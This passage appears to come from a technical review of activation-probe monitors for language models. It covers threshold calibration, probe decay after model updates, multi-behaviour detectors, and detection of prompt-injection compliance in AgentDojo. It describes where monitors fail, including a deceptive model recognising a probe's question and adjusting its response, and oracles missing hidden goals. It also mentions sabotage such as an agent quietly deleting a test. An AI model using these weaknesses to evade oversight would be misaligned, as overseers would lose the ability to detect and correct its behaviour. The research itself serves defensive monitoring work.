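The third setting used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses software tools and one tool's output contains an attacker's planted instruction. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The monitor read the agent's activations at the first step after the planted instruction and had to predict whether the agent would follow that instruction. In the fourth setting, the monitor had to predict whether a web-browsing agent would fail at its task.

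Gao set each threshold on separate harmless cases so that, with 95% confidence, the false positive rate would stay below 5% or 10%. The table gives the detection rate on the test data, with the measured false positive rate in brackets.

| Setting | AUROC | Detection, 5% budget | Detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
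| AgentDojo, last token | 0.803 | 5.3% (0%) | 52.6% (18.7%) |
| AgentDojo, mean over tokens | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 10.5% (0%) |
| Web agent | 0.874 | no threshold possible | no threshold possible |

The monitors in the first two rows combine activations with features of the text. The activations did help, since monitors that used only the text detected 37.8% of the high-stakes inputs and 61.3% of the refusals with the 5% budget.

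The agent attempted each AgentDojo task ten times, and Gao counted the ten attempts as one case. In 38 of the 82 test cases, the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. The monitor that averaged activations over all tokens had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts, but with the 5% budget it caught none of the 38. Gao's primary monitor, which read only the last token, caught two. As in the example with ten texts, a few high-scoring harmless cases can raise the threshold above the scores of nearly all the unsafe ones while the AUROC stays fairly high.

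The AgentDojo test included too few unsafe cases to show how such monitors usually perform. Before the test, Gao set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases, and labelled the result insufficiently supported because there were only 38. Detecting two of the 38 is compatible with a true detection rate between 0.6% and 17.8%. Grouping ten attempts into each case also makes the test harder, because one high-scoring attempt is enough to make a harmless case count as a false alarm.

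The last-token monitor exceeded the 10% budget, raising false alarms on 14 of the 75 cases with a harmless attempt, or 18.7%. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so the two sets evidently differed. False alarms can also be concentrated in one part of the data, which an overall rate doesn't show. With the 5% budget, the text-based monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those that involved the messaging service Slack.

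For the high-stakes inputs, part of the problem was too little calibration data. Gao had only 69 harmless cases for setting the threshold, so the threshold had to be the highest score among them. This gave a measured false positive rate of 0.7%, although 5% was allowed. For refusals, there were 372 harmless cases, and the main limit was the probe itself. Even a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, without the 95% guarantee, caught only about 75% of refusals.

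Training a probe for the range of false positive rates the operator will accept may improve detection. Gao retrained the refusal probe to rank cases well at false positive rates up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection with the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. A similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%, and Gao had already seen the test results, so the evidence for this approach is tentative.

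### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The strictest threshold that m harmless cases can supply is their highest score. The danger is that all m happen to miss the high-scoring end of the distribution. Each case has a 95% chance of falling outside the top 5% of harmless scores, so all m fall outside it with probability 0.95^m. Only then will the threshold allow more than 5% false alarms. In general, an operator who wants a false positive rate of at most α, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong, needs

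m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| False positive rate allowed (α) | Harmless cases needed (δ = 5%) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0625% (1% divided by 16) | 4,792 |
| 0.01% (1% divided by 100) | 29,956 |

The web agent in Gao's study had 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for the 10% budget, so Gao set no threshold.

These numbers are minimums. With 59 cases and the threshold at the highest score, the false positive rate will average 1 in 60, or 1.7%, and the operator misses detections that a threshold allowing the full 5% would have caught. With 372 cases, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score and still guarantee a false positive rate below 5%.

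The cases must also be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case, and they must come from the same distribution as the cases in use. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* simulates what can go wrong with too few cases. Twelve detectors had thresholds that produced no false alarms on two calibration series. On new data, their individual false positive rates ranged from 4% to 58%, and their combined rate was 98.5%.

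All the probes can share the same harmless cases, because setting a threshold requires no positive examples and one pass through the model produces the activations for every probe. Sixteen probes at 0.0625% each therefore need 4,792 harmless cases in total, instead of 16 times as many. But the 95% guarantee covers each threshold separately. For 95% confidence that all 16 thresholds are safe at once, we also have to divide δ by 16, which raises the number of cases to 9,227.

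An operator who cares only about the combined false positive rate needs far fewer harmless cases. The operator first expresses each probe's score in standard deviations above its harmless average, estimated on other data. They then take the highest of the 16 scores for each harmless case and set a single threshold on these highest scores. A combined rate of 1% then needs only 299 cases, and the threshold automatically allows for correlations between the probes. However, one noisy probe can produce most of the allowed false positives.

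The probes can share negative examples only if those texts contain none of the behaviours on the list. If the threshold is the highest score in the pool, a single overlooked case of sabotage can raise the sabotage probe's threshold above the scores of most real sabotage. Sharing therefore requires checking thousands of texts for all 16 behaviours. Each probe also needs its own positive examples and usually its own near misses.

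### When the model changes

Developers retrain and replace their models, and a probe's weights fit the activations of one version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes for four targets on two small open models, then applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Compressing the model by storing its weights less precisely lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 0.8–3.3% of the tests, depending on the type of compression. Fine-tuning, which retrains a model on new examples, lowered it by at least that much in 43–54%.

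The same updates affected the four kinds of probe very differently. Updates caused large drops in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for requests that a model should refuse. Two kinds of fine-tuning retrained how the models handle personal information, which probably explains some of the difference. A developer with 20 probes would have to check each one after an update, because one probe still working is poor evidence that another does.

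Repairing a probe after a model update can take less work than building it. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, so that the old probe could be used on them. This repaired all 111 damaged probes in the trial, though the standard was lenient: a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or reached 0.70. All probes at one layer can use the same map, because the map depends only on the model, the update and the layer.

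Sometimes an update also makes the information itself harder to read. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while a model went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Refitting the probe on the new activations raised the score only to 0.792. In Duan's study, by contrast, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

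A probe may need a new threshold after a model update even if it still ranks texts well. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for a false positive rate of 1% and kept them fixed through public updates of open models. The rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so none of these failures would have met Duan's criteria for a damaged probe, which use only the AUROC.

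This can happen because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the order stays the same, but about 15% of harmless texts will now exceed a threshold that 1% exceeded before. Shire and Kim scored their stored harmless texts with the new model and reset the thresholds. This restored the target rate in all nine tests of their first phase, with no new labels. A developer with many probes could reset all the thresholds from the same stored texts.

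### Moving probes to a new model

When a company replaces a model, reusing the old probes would avoid collecting labels again. This is easiest if the new model is built from the old one. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The direction from harmless to harmful activations had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUROC on the original test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

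Rotation weakens a probe less than one might expect from the angles. If two classes form equally wide, round clouds and the direction between them rotates by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of its signal, or 87% at 30°. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88–98%, more than this formula gives for their angles. Some of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

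The thresholds carried over less well. On a second test set, the base models' probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. When applied to the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38–68%.

Unrelated models have activations of different lengths, so a probe for one may not even fit another. To solve this, Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, use a fixed set of several hundred reference texts, called anchors. They describe each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors, so with 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the model. They train a probe on these lists for one model and apply it to another. The new model only has to process the anchors once, without labels.

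On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC in each group of tasks. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on its own model would have about 0.84 on the next. The AUROC for detecting unsafe replies to BeaverTails, one set of prompts, fell from 0.949 to 0.864. The losses in detection at a 10% false positive rate were larger.

Some transfers failed completely. Transferred probes that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, although a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. The model therefore contained the information, but the transferred probes did not detect it. Bakker and Louizos could identify this failure only because they had labels for the new model. Without labels, a developer who transfers 20 probes has no direct way to know which of them still work, so the developer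 still needs labelled data for testing even if transfer saves training data.

Lee and Kondor moved 11 probes together from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to Mistral, again without labels for the new model. They used unlabelled texts to fit a map between the two models, limited to the directions that at least one of the probes uses. They report AUROCs for five of the targets, ranging from 0.67 for jailbreaks to 0.97 for sentiment. The AUROC for toxicity was 0.93, compared with 0.98 on the original model.

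### Behaviours without a probe

A behaviour that nobody thought to label has no probe, and using more computation, collecting more harmless texts or allowing more alarms won't provide one. Even a hundred linear probes at one layer read at most 100 of the 8,192 dimensions of its activations.

Lee and Kondor measured how much such a bank can miss. They built one from eight probes, six for categories of harm and two for toxicity and sentiment, and left out privacy violations. They then trained a privacy probe on the original model and moved it to Mistral in two ways. Its AUROC was 0.93 with a map between the full activations, but 0.68 with a map restricted to the directions that the eight probes use. If the scores followed bell curves, a probe with an AUROC of 0.68 would detect about 5% of privacy violations at a 1% false positive rate.

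Even this comparison makes the bank look better than it would be on an unlisted behaviour, because the privacy probe was trained on labelled examples. An unlisted behaviour has none, so no one knows how to weight the eight scores, and the bank raises an alarm only if the behaviour happens to push one of them above its threshold.

Developers can guess at further behaviours and add probes for them if they can find or invent examples. Behaviours they don't guess will still have no probe, and each probe they add lowers the false-alarm rate allowed for each of the others. In the example with signals of 4 and a total of 1%, extending the list from 16 behaviours to 100 would lower detection of the original 16 from 78% to 61%.

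## Can one detector cover several behaviours?

Separate probes need labelled examples, thresholds and tests for every behaviour. Several groups have tried to share some of that work across behaviours. They can train a single classifier with many outputs, combine simpler detectors with logical rules, or have a language model work from a written description of each behaviour. Each option saves some work, but all still need confirmed cases of each behaviour for testing.

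### A linear classifier with many outputs

A multi-label classifier has one output for each behaviour, and any number of outputs can be high at once. A linear one computes K scores from the same activation, with sₖ = wₖ·x + bₖ for behaviour k. Let yᵢₖ be 1 if example i shows behaviour k and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢₖ = σ(wₖ·xᵢ + bₖ). With a separate logistic loss and penalty for each output, training minimises

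Σₖ [ −Σᵢ ( yᵢₖ ln pᵢₖ + (1 − yᵢₖ) ln(1 − pᵢₖ) ) + (λ/2)‖wₖ‖² ]

The bracket for behaviour k contains only wₖ and bₖ, so the weights for sycophancy have no effect on the bracket for deception. Minimising the sum therefore means minimising each bracket separately, which is what logistic regression does for a single probe. A linear classifier with 20 outputs is the same as 20 separate probes trained on the same examples with the same penalty. Keeping all the weights in one matrix makes the classifier tidier to run, but it doesn't detect anything the separate probes would miss.

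Sharing the training set can even add work. Labelling 5,000 texts for 20 behaviours takes 100,000 labels. Builders can avoid this by assuming that an example of one behaviour shows none of the others, but then a sycophantic lie collected as an example of sycophancy is mislabelled as not deceptive. Builders can instead leave the unknown labels out of the loss, which amounts to training each probe on its own data.

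The outputs affect one another only if they are computed together. A multi-class classifier does this with the softmax function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a sycophantic lie scores 4 for deception, 4 for sycophancy and 0 for sabotage. Separate sigmoids give 0.98, 0.98 and 0.50. Softmax gives 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, so none of the behaviours reaches a threshold of 0.5, even though two have high scores.

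The outputs can also share a hidden layer, which makes the detector a small neural network rather than a linear classifier. This layer learns features from the examples of every behaviour, so a behaviour with few examples may benefit from features learned for the others. However, adding a behaviour may mean retraining the shared layer, which all the other outputs depend on.

### Building behaviours out of simpler elements

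*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) breaks behaviours into parts so that different behaviours can share training data. The idea comes from network security, where defenders exchange written rules for recognising attacks. The classifier detects 23 of these parts, called "cognitive elements", and logical rules combine them to identify nine types of misuse.

| Kind of element | Elements |
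|---|---|
| Instruction to the user | buy; click or enter; download or install; go somewhere; grant or approve; provide or give; send or transfer |
| Task | create content; build trust; write a database query in SQL |
| Behaviour | engage emotionally; threaten; spread hate speech; pose as a human; be sycophantic; endorse conspiracies |
| Topic | taxation; incorrect SQL; electoral politics; personal information; payment tools; LGBTQ+; ethnicity and race |

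Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write short sentences expressing each element, and trained on 300 examples per element. Feeding the sentences to the monitored model gave only a weak signal, so they asked the model to think about the element while revising each sentence. As it wrote the revision, they recorded the output of the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, instead of the usual activations. They recorded this at consecutive middle and later layers.

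The classifier is a recurrent neural network, which processes tokens in order and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones. It works on segments of five tokens and has 23 outputs. Each output has its own logistic loss, as in the linear case, but they all share the same recurrent layers, so the classifier is not equivalent to 23 separate probes.

Each training example has a positive label for one element and negative labels for the other 22. This reduces the labelling work but makes some labels wrong. For example, the threat "You will regret this unless you pay me" also tells somebody to send money, but it is labelled as a negative example of "send or transfer". The classifier still learned to detect several elements at once. In 54% of the misuse dialogues it caught, at least one token had several active elements.

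### Working through the phishing rule

An element counts as present if its probability passes a threshold at any token in a chosen window, which in most of the experiments was the whole conversation. The rule for phishing is

create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

Rozenfeld and colleagues' version in words has "grant" where their formula has "provide". The table applies the formula to four invented conversations.

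| What the model does | Create content | Click or enter | Provide or give | Personal information | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an email from a fake bank that asks for a password through a link | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Explains why nobody should share a password | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Tells a user which button to click to change the font | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Writes a shop's newsletter with a link to click | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

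Requiring two elements at once removes many chance errors. If the classifier wrongly detected each element in 5% of harmless conversations, and these errors were independent, the rule would fire by mistake in about 0.7% of those conversations (0.05 × (1 − 0.95³)).

The mistake with the newsletter is different, because the classifier classifies both elements correctly but the rule is too broad. An operator can narrow the rule without retraining anything, for example by requiring personal information as well as a link. The narrower rule would miss a phishing email that only asks the reader to click.

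If the rule is applied to a whole conversation, unrelated messages can trigger it together. For example, a poem in the first reply can activate "create content", and a tax question an hour later can activate "personal information". False positives are therefore more likely in long conversations, as they are for any probe that takes the maximum over tokens.

To calculate an AUROC, Rozenfeld and colleagues needed a graded score for each rule. When a rule required several elements together, they took the geometric mean of the elements' probabilities, which is low if even one element is missing. Two elements at 0.9 give √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.9, while one at 0.99 and one at 0.01 give √(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.10.

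### How well the rules worked

The main tests used Mistral-7B. For each type of misuse, GPT-4.1 generated 100 test dialogues that showed it and 500 harmless dialogues on closely related subjects. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL with an activation classifier they trained directly on the nine types of misuse. They also ran both on ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of exchanges with an AI assistant.

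| Measure | GAVEL | Classifier trained on misuse types |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, average over nine types | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| AUROC, phishing | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| False positive rate, related harmless dialogues, average | under 1% | 7% |
| False positive rate, harmless dialogues related to phishing | 0% | 35% |
| False positive rate, UltraChat | 8.8% | 3% |

GAVEL did better on the dialogues that closely resembled misuse and worse on ordinary traffic. At a rate of 8.8%, a million harmless conversations would produce 88,000 false alarms, too many for people to read, although a language model could check them in a cascade. On DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues, the rate was only 0.8%. Broad rules may explain part of the difference. The rule for election propaganda requires only "create content" and "electoral politics", so a school essay about an election would satisfy it.

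The comparison doesn't show that rules beat dedicated probes. GAVEL was compared with a single multi-class classifier, whose listed training data are 9,000 misuse dialogues, 1,000 of each type, and no harmless ones. This data could teach the classifier to tell phishing from tax scams, but not from an innocent conversation about phishing, so its false positive rate of 35% is not very surprising. GAVEL had no harmless training dialogues either, but its rules specify part of the distinction. A phishing probe trained with harmless dialogues that resemble phishing would have been a stronger baseline.

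Some results also vary within the paper. The false positive rate for e-commerce scams is 0% in the main comparison, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in a test of which activations to use.

Computation is much less of a problem. On one graphics card, GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B takes for each token, or less than 1%. The same sentences and rules also worked on three other open models, though each model needed a new classifier. Ordinary probes can be moved in a similar way, by running their labelled texts through the new model and fitting the probe again. In tests of four misuse types in Spanish and Mandarin, GAVEL detected 86–98% of cases with at most 2% false positives, although its training sentences were in English.

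GPT-4, prompted as a judge, can cover all nine types without any training sentences. Given the same definitions as GAVEL, it did about as well on the plain dialogues. When Rozenfeld and colleagues mixed large amounts of unrelated chatter into the misuse, GPT-4's detection rates fell to between 0% and 55%, while GAVEL's stayed between 86% and 100%.

### Twenty-three training sets for nine behaviours

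GAVEL needed more training sets than it had behaviours to detect, so it saves sets only if later behaviours can reuse its elements. Its nine rules suggest that later behaviours could reuse some elements but that most would also need a new one. "Create content" appears in four rules, and 14 of the 23 elements appear in at least two. But seven of the rules need at least one element that no other rule uses, such as "taxation" for tax scams. Once those seven are in place, adding "personal information" is enough for the other two, phishing and e-commerce scams.

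If each behaviour beyond the first nine needs half a new element on average, GAVEL needs 23 + (K − 9)/2 sets for K behaviours. A bank of probes needs K sets, so GAVEL needs fewer only when K is greater than 37. If each further behaviour needs one new element, GAVEL always needs 14 more sets than the probes.

Counting sets is a little unfair to GAVEL, since its 300 short sentences per element are easier to produce than 1,000 long dialogues per behaviour, but an ordinary probe often needs only a few hundred examples. Rozenfeld and colleagues also released a tool that uses language models to propose the elements and rules and write the sentences. With it, they detected 76% of the phishing cases from one outside dataset and 91–98% of the cases in three other categories, but they give no false positive rates for these tests.

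In one additional experiment, Rozenfeld and colleagues reused the "build trust" element, combining it with one for healthcare topics to detect a model slipping self-promotion into medical advice. The combined rule detected 73% of cases, compared with 24% for GPT-4.

A rule-based detector still needs labelled examples of the behaviour itself. Rozenfeld and colleagues set aside 50 misuse dialogues of each type for calibrating thresholds, along with 20 checked dialogues for each element, and used 100 more misuse dialogues of each type for testing. Someone must also be able to write the rule. The nine types of misuse are mostly visible combinations of a topic and an action, but it is much less clear which elements would define deliberate underperformance on a test, where the text may contain only a wrong answer.

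### Several boundaries for one broad label

If nobody knows how to break a behaviour into parts, the training procedure can look for the parts. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses K linear probes for one broad label, such as "harmful", and raises an alarm if any of them fires. Each probe has a flat boundary (a hyperplane), so the activations that trigger none of the probes form a region with flat sides, which the paper calls a polytope. It credits the idea to earlier work by Chen, As and Krause.

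A single linear probe cannot detect two kinds of harm if they shift activations in opposite directions from harmless text. Suppose the first component of the activation, x₁, is 0 for harmless texts, 4 for one kind of harm and −4 for the other. No single threshold on x₁ separates the harmless texts from both kinds of harm, but two probes with scores x₁ − 2 and −x₁ − 2 do. Harmless texts score −2 on both probes, while each kind of harm scores 2 on one of them.

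During training, every harmless token must score below zero on all K probes. Each harmful token is assigned to one probe, which must score it above zero. The training procedure makes these assignments, so nobody has to label which kind of harm each example shows.

On the models in the study, a single linear probe and a non-linear probe with 16 boundaries separated harmful from harmless activations about equally well. The examples came from the BeaverTails dataset, with 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies used for fitting. The kinds of harm in that dataset may overlap enough for one direction to detect them all. The extra boundaries helped more when the researchers fine-tuned a model to lower its detector scores. Honesty on the MASK benchmark rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, and to 0.75 with several.

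This method saves the work of sorting harmful examples into kinds, but the training set must still contain every kind. If a new kind of harm shifts activations at right angles to the weight vectors of all K linear probes, all K scores stay the same. The probes' combined alarms must also stay within a single limit. An operator who wants the detection rate for fraud or for threats still has to label those cases, because the combined alarm gives only an overall rate.

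### Asking a question before probing

Another way to share work across behaviours is to prompt the monitored model with what to look for. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested this method, which they call prompted probing, at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. They put a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text, asked for a yes or no, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt.

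One could also use the model's answer directly. The model scores each possible next token by rescaling its last activation and taking a weighted sum of the entries. The score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" is therefore the output of a linear probe with the fixed direction u_Yes − u_No, where each u is the weight vector for that word. This direction is the same for every question, so this method needs no labelled examples. Prompted probing instead learns a direction for each behaviour, using activations from about three quarters of the way through the model.

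The question makes monitoring take more compute, because the model has to process the text again as something to assess. Putting the question after the text limits the extra compute, because the model can process the text once and then each question separately. For a text of 1,000 tokens and 20 questions of 40 tokens each, that makes 1,000 + 20 × 40 = 1,800 tokens. If each question came before the text, the model would have to reprocess the text for every question, which makes 20 × 1,040 = 20,800 tokens. Ordinary probes need no additional tokens.

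Tillman and Mossing tested probes for harassment, violence, wrong answers to difficult factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes did better than probes on the same text without a question, and their advantage was largest with few labelled examples. With enough examples, even the ordinary probes could outperform the model's direct answer. This gap was especially large for wrong answers, presumably because a model that has just given a wrong answer will often also label it correct.

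Prompted probes also kept their advantage fairly well under distribution shift. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English text and tested them on other languages, and ran a similar test with conversations and single messages. Among probes that performed equally well on familiar data, prompted ones did at least as well as ordinary ones on unfamiliar data. But both kinds of probe used only the last token, and attention pooling might have narrowed the gap. Tillman and Mossing also report anecdotally that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset, did as well as their best methods or slightly better.

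Using a question reduces the number of labels needed for each behaviour, but not the number of probes. Each behaviour still needs its own question, labelled examples, learned direction and short additional computation. A model that has learned to deceive its overseers could also recognise the question and adjust its response, which Tillman and Mossing warn might make the monitor fail completely. Ordinary probes avoid this risk because they need no question and only use activations that the model computes anyway.

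### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What word is this model hiding?" In principle, one oracle could replace the separate probes and answer questions about any number of behaviours without a training set for each. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) credits Karvonen and colleagues with introducing the method in 2025.

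In Bersia and Gaintseva's version, the oracle starts as a copy of the monitored model, Qwen3-8B. They run the monitored model on a text and save its layer 18 activation for each token of its reply. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. As the oracle processes the prompt, they add one saved activation to its own activation at each placeholder. They train the oracle to answer a large set of questions correctly, which took about 18 hours on one graphics card.

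They tested oracles on models they had trained to keep a secret word: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. These models could give hints but were not supposed to say the word. The table shows that, for models that gave hints and had no other fine-tuning data, oracles became worse at finding the secret when their training used activations from the model that hid it, although one might expect them to improve.

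| Source of the activations in the oracle's training | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the word in question | 35% | 51% |

The oracle failed to name the hidden word, but linear probes on its own activations identified the word far more often than chance, so the information still reached it. The probability the oracle gave to the right word recovered most consistently when Bersia and Gaintseva removed its fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 only. In another test, one model hid both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on the leaf model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and an oracle trained on the moon model did the reverse.

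The oracle probably learned to ignore the secret word because the word left a trace in nearly all the training activations but was almost never the answer to a training question. A developer who retrains an oracle after each update of the monitored model could have the same problem. If an update gave the model a hidden goal, the new oracle might fail to report that goal. However, the experiment covers only five words and one base model, and the effect was smaller on models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret.

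Linear probes trained on the monitored models' activations identified the hidden words almost perfectly, compared with 94% for the best oracle. But the probes only had to choose between the five words and "no secret", while the oracle had to produce the word. The probes' training and test examples also came from the same fine-tuned models, so the probes may have identified the model rather than the word.

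An oracle therefore removes the need for labelled examples in training, but not in testing. Its answer that nothing is wrong is evidence only to the extent that it has found the same behaviour in known cases, so an operator checking for 20 behaviours needs known cases of all 20.

### A probe built on request

A language model can also write the training examples for a new linear probe. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) built an agent called HARP that does this. Given a concept in words, HARP writes 25 minimal-pair sentences, which differ as little as possible except in whether they express the concept. It runs them through the monitored model and takes the difference of means as the direction θ. The score of a new text is the highest value of θ·x over its tokens. The resulting probe takes no more computation to run than any other linear probe.

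They tested HARP on ten concepts from AxBench, a public benchmark, with Gemma 2 9B as the monitored model. One concept was references to objects in JSON, a common data format. Some of the negative examples were unrelated texts, and others were "hard negatives", such as code that handles data but never mentions JSON. The table gives the average AUROC over the ten concepts.

| Detector | All negatives | Hard negatives only |
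|---|---|---|
| HARP's probe | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| Ready-made feature | 0.704 | 0.693 |

The ready-made features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns many thousands of directions from activations without labels. Each of the ten concepts was originally a description of one such feature, yet the features were the weakest detectors. HARP also did slightly better than the oracle at detecting whether a fine-tuned model assumed its user was male or female (94% accuracy against 91%). The oracle did better at guessing a secret word (80% against 73%), a task for which HARP searched a database of activations instead of building a probe.

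The comparison on AxBench leaves out a probe trained on labelled examples, so it doesn't show how much accuracy HARP loses by writing its own. The hard-negative results are also rough, because each concept had only two to eight such texts, and each text accounts for between an eighth and a half of its concept's AUROC.

Natarajan and colleagues' results suggest that the loss can be large for deception, since their probes built from written descriptions did much worse than probes trained on replies from the test sets.

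Examples of behaviours are harder to write than examples of the topics in AxBench. A sentence that mentions JSON is an example of that topic, but a sentence about an engineer who sabotages a project is not an example of a model sabotaging one. A probe built from such sentences may detect sabotage as a topic, and would then flag crime novels and security manuals but miss an agent that quietly deletes a test. Any further test sentences HARP wrote would have the same flaw, so finding the mistake requires testing the probe on records of real sabotage.
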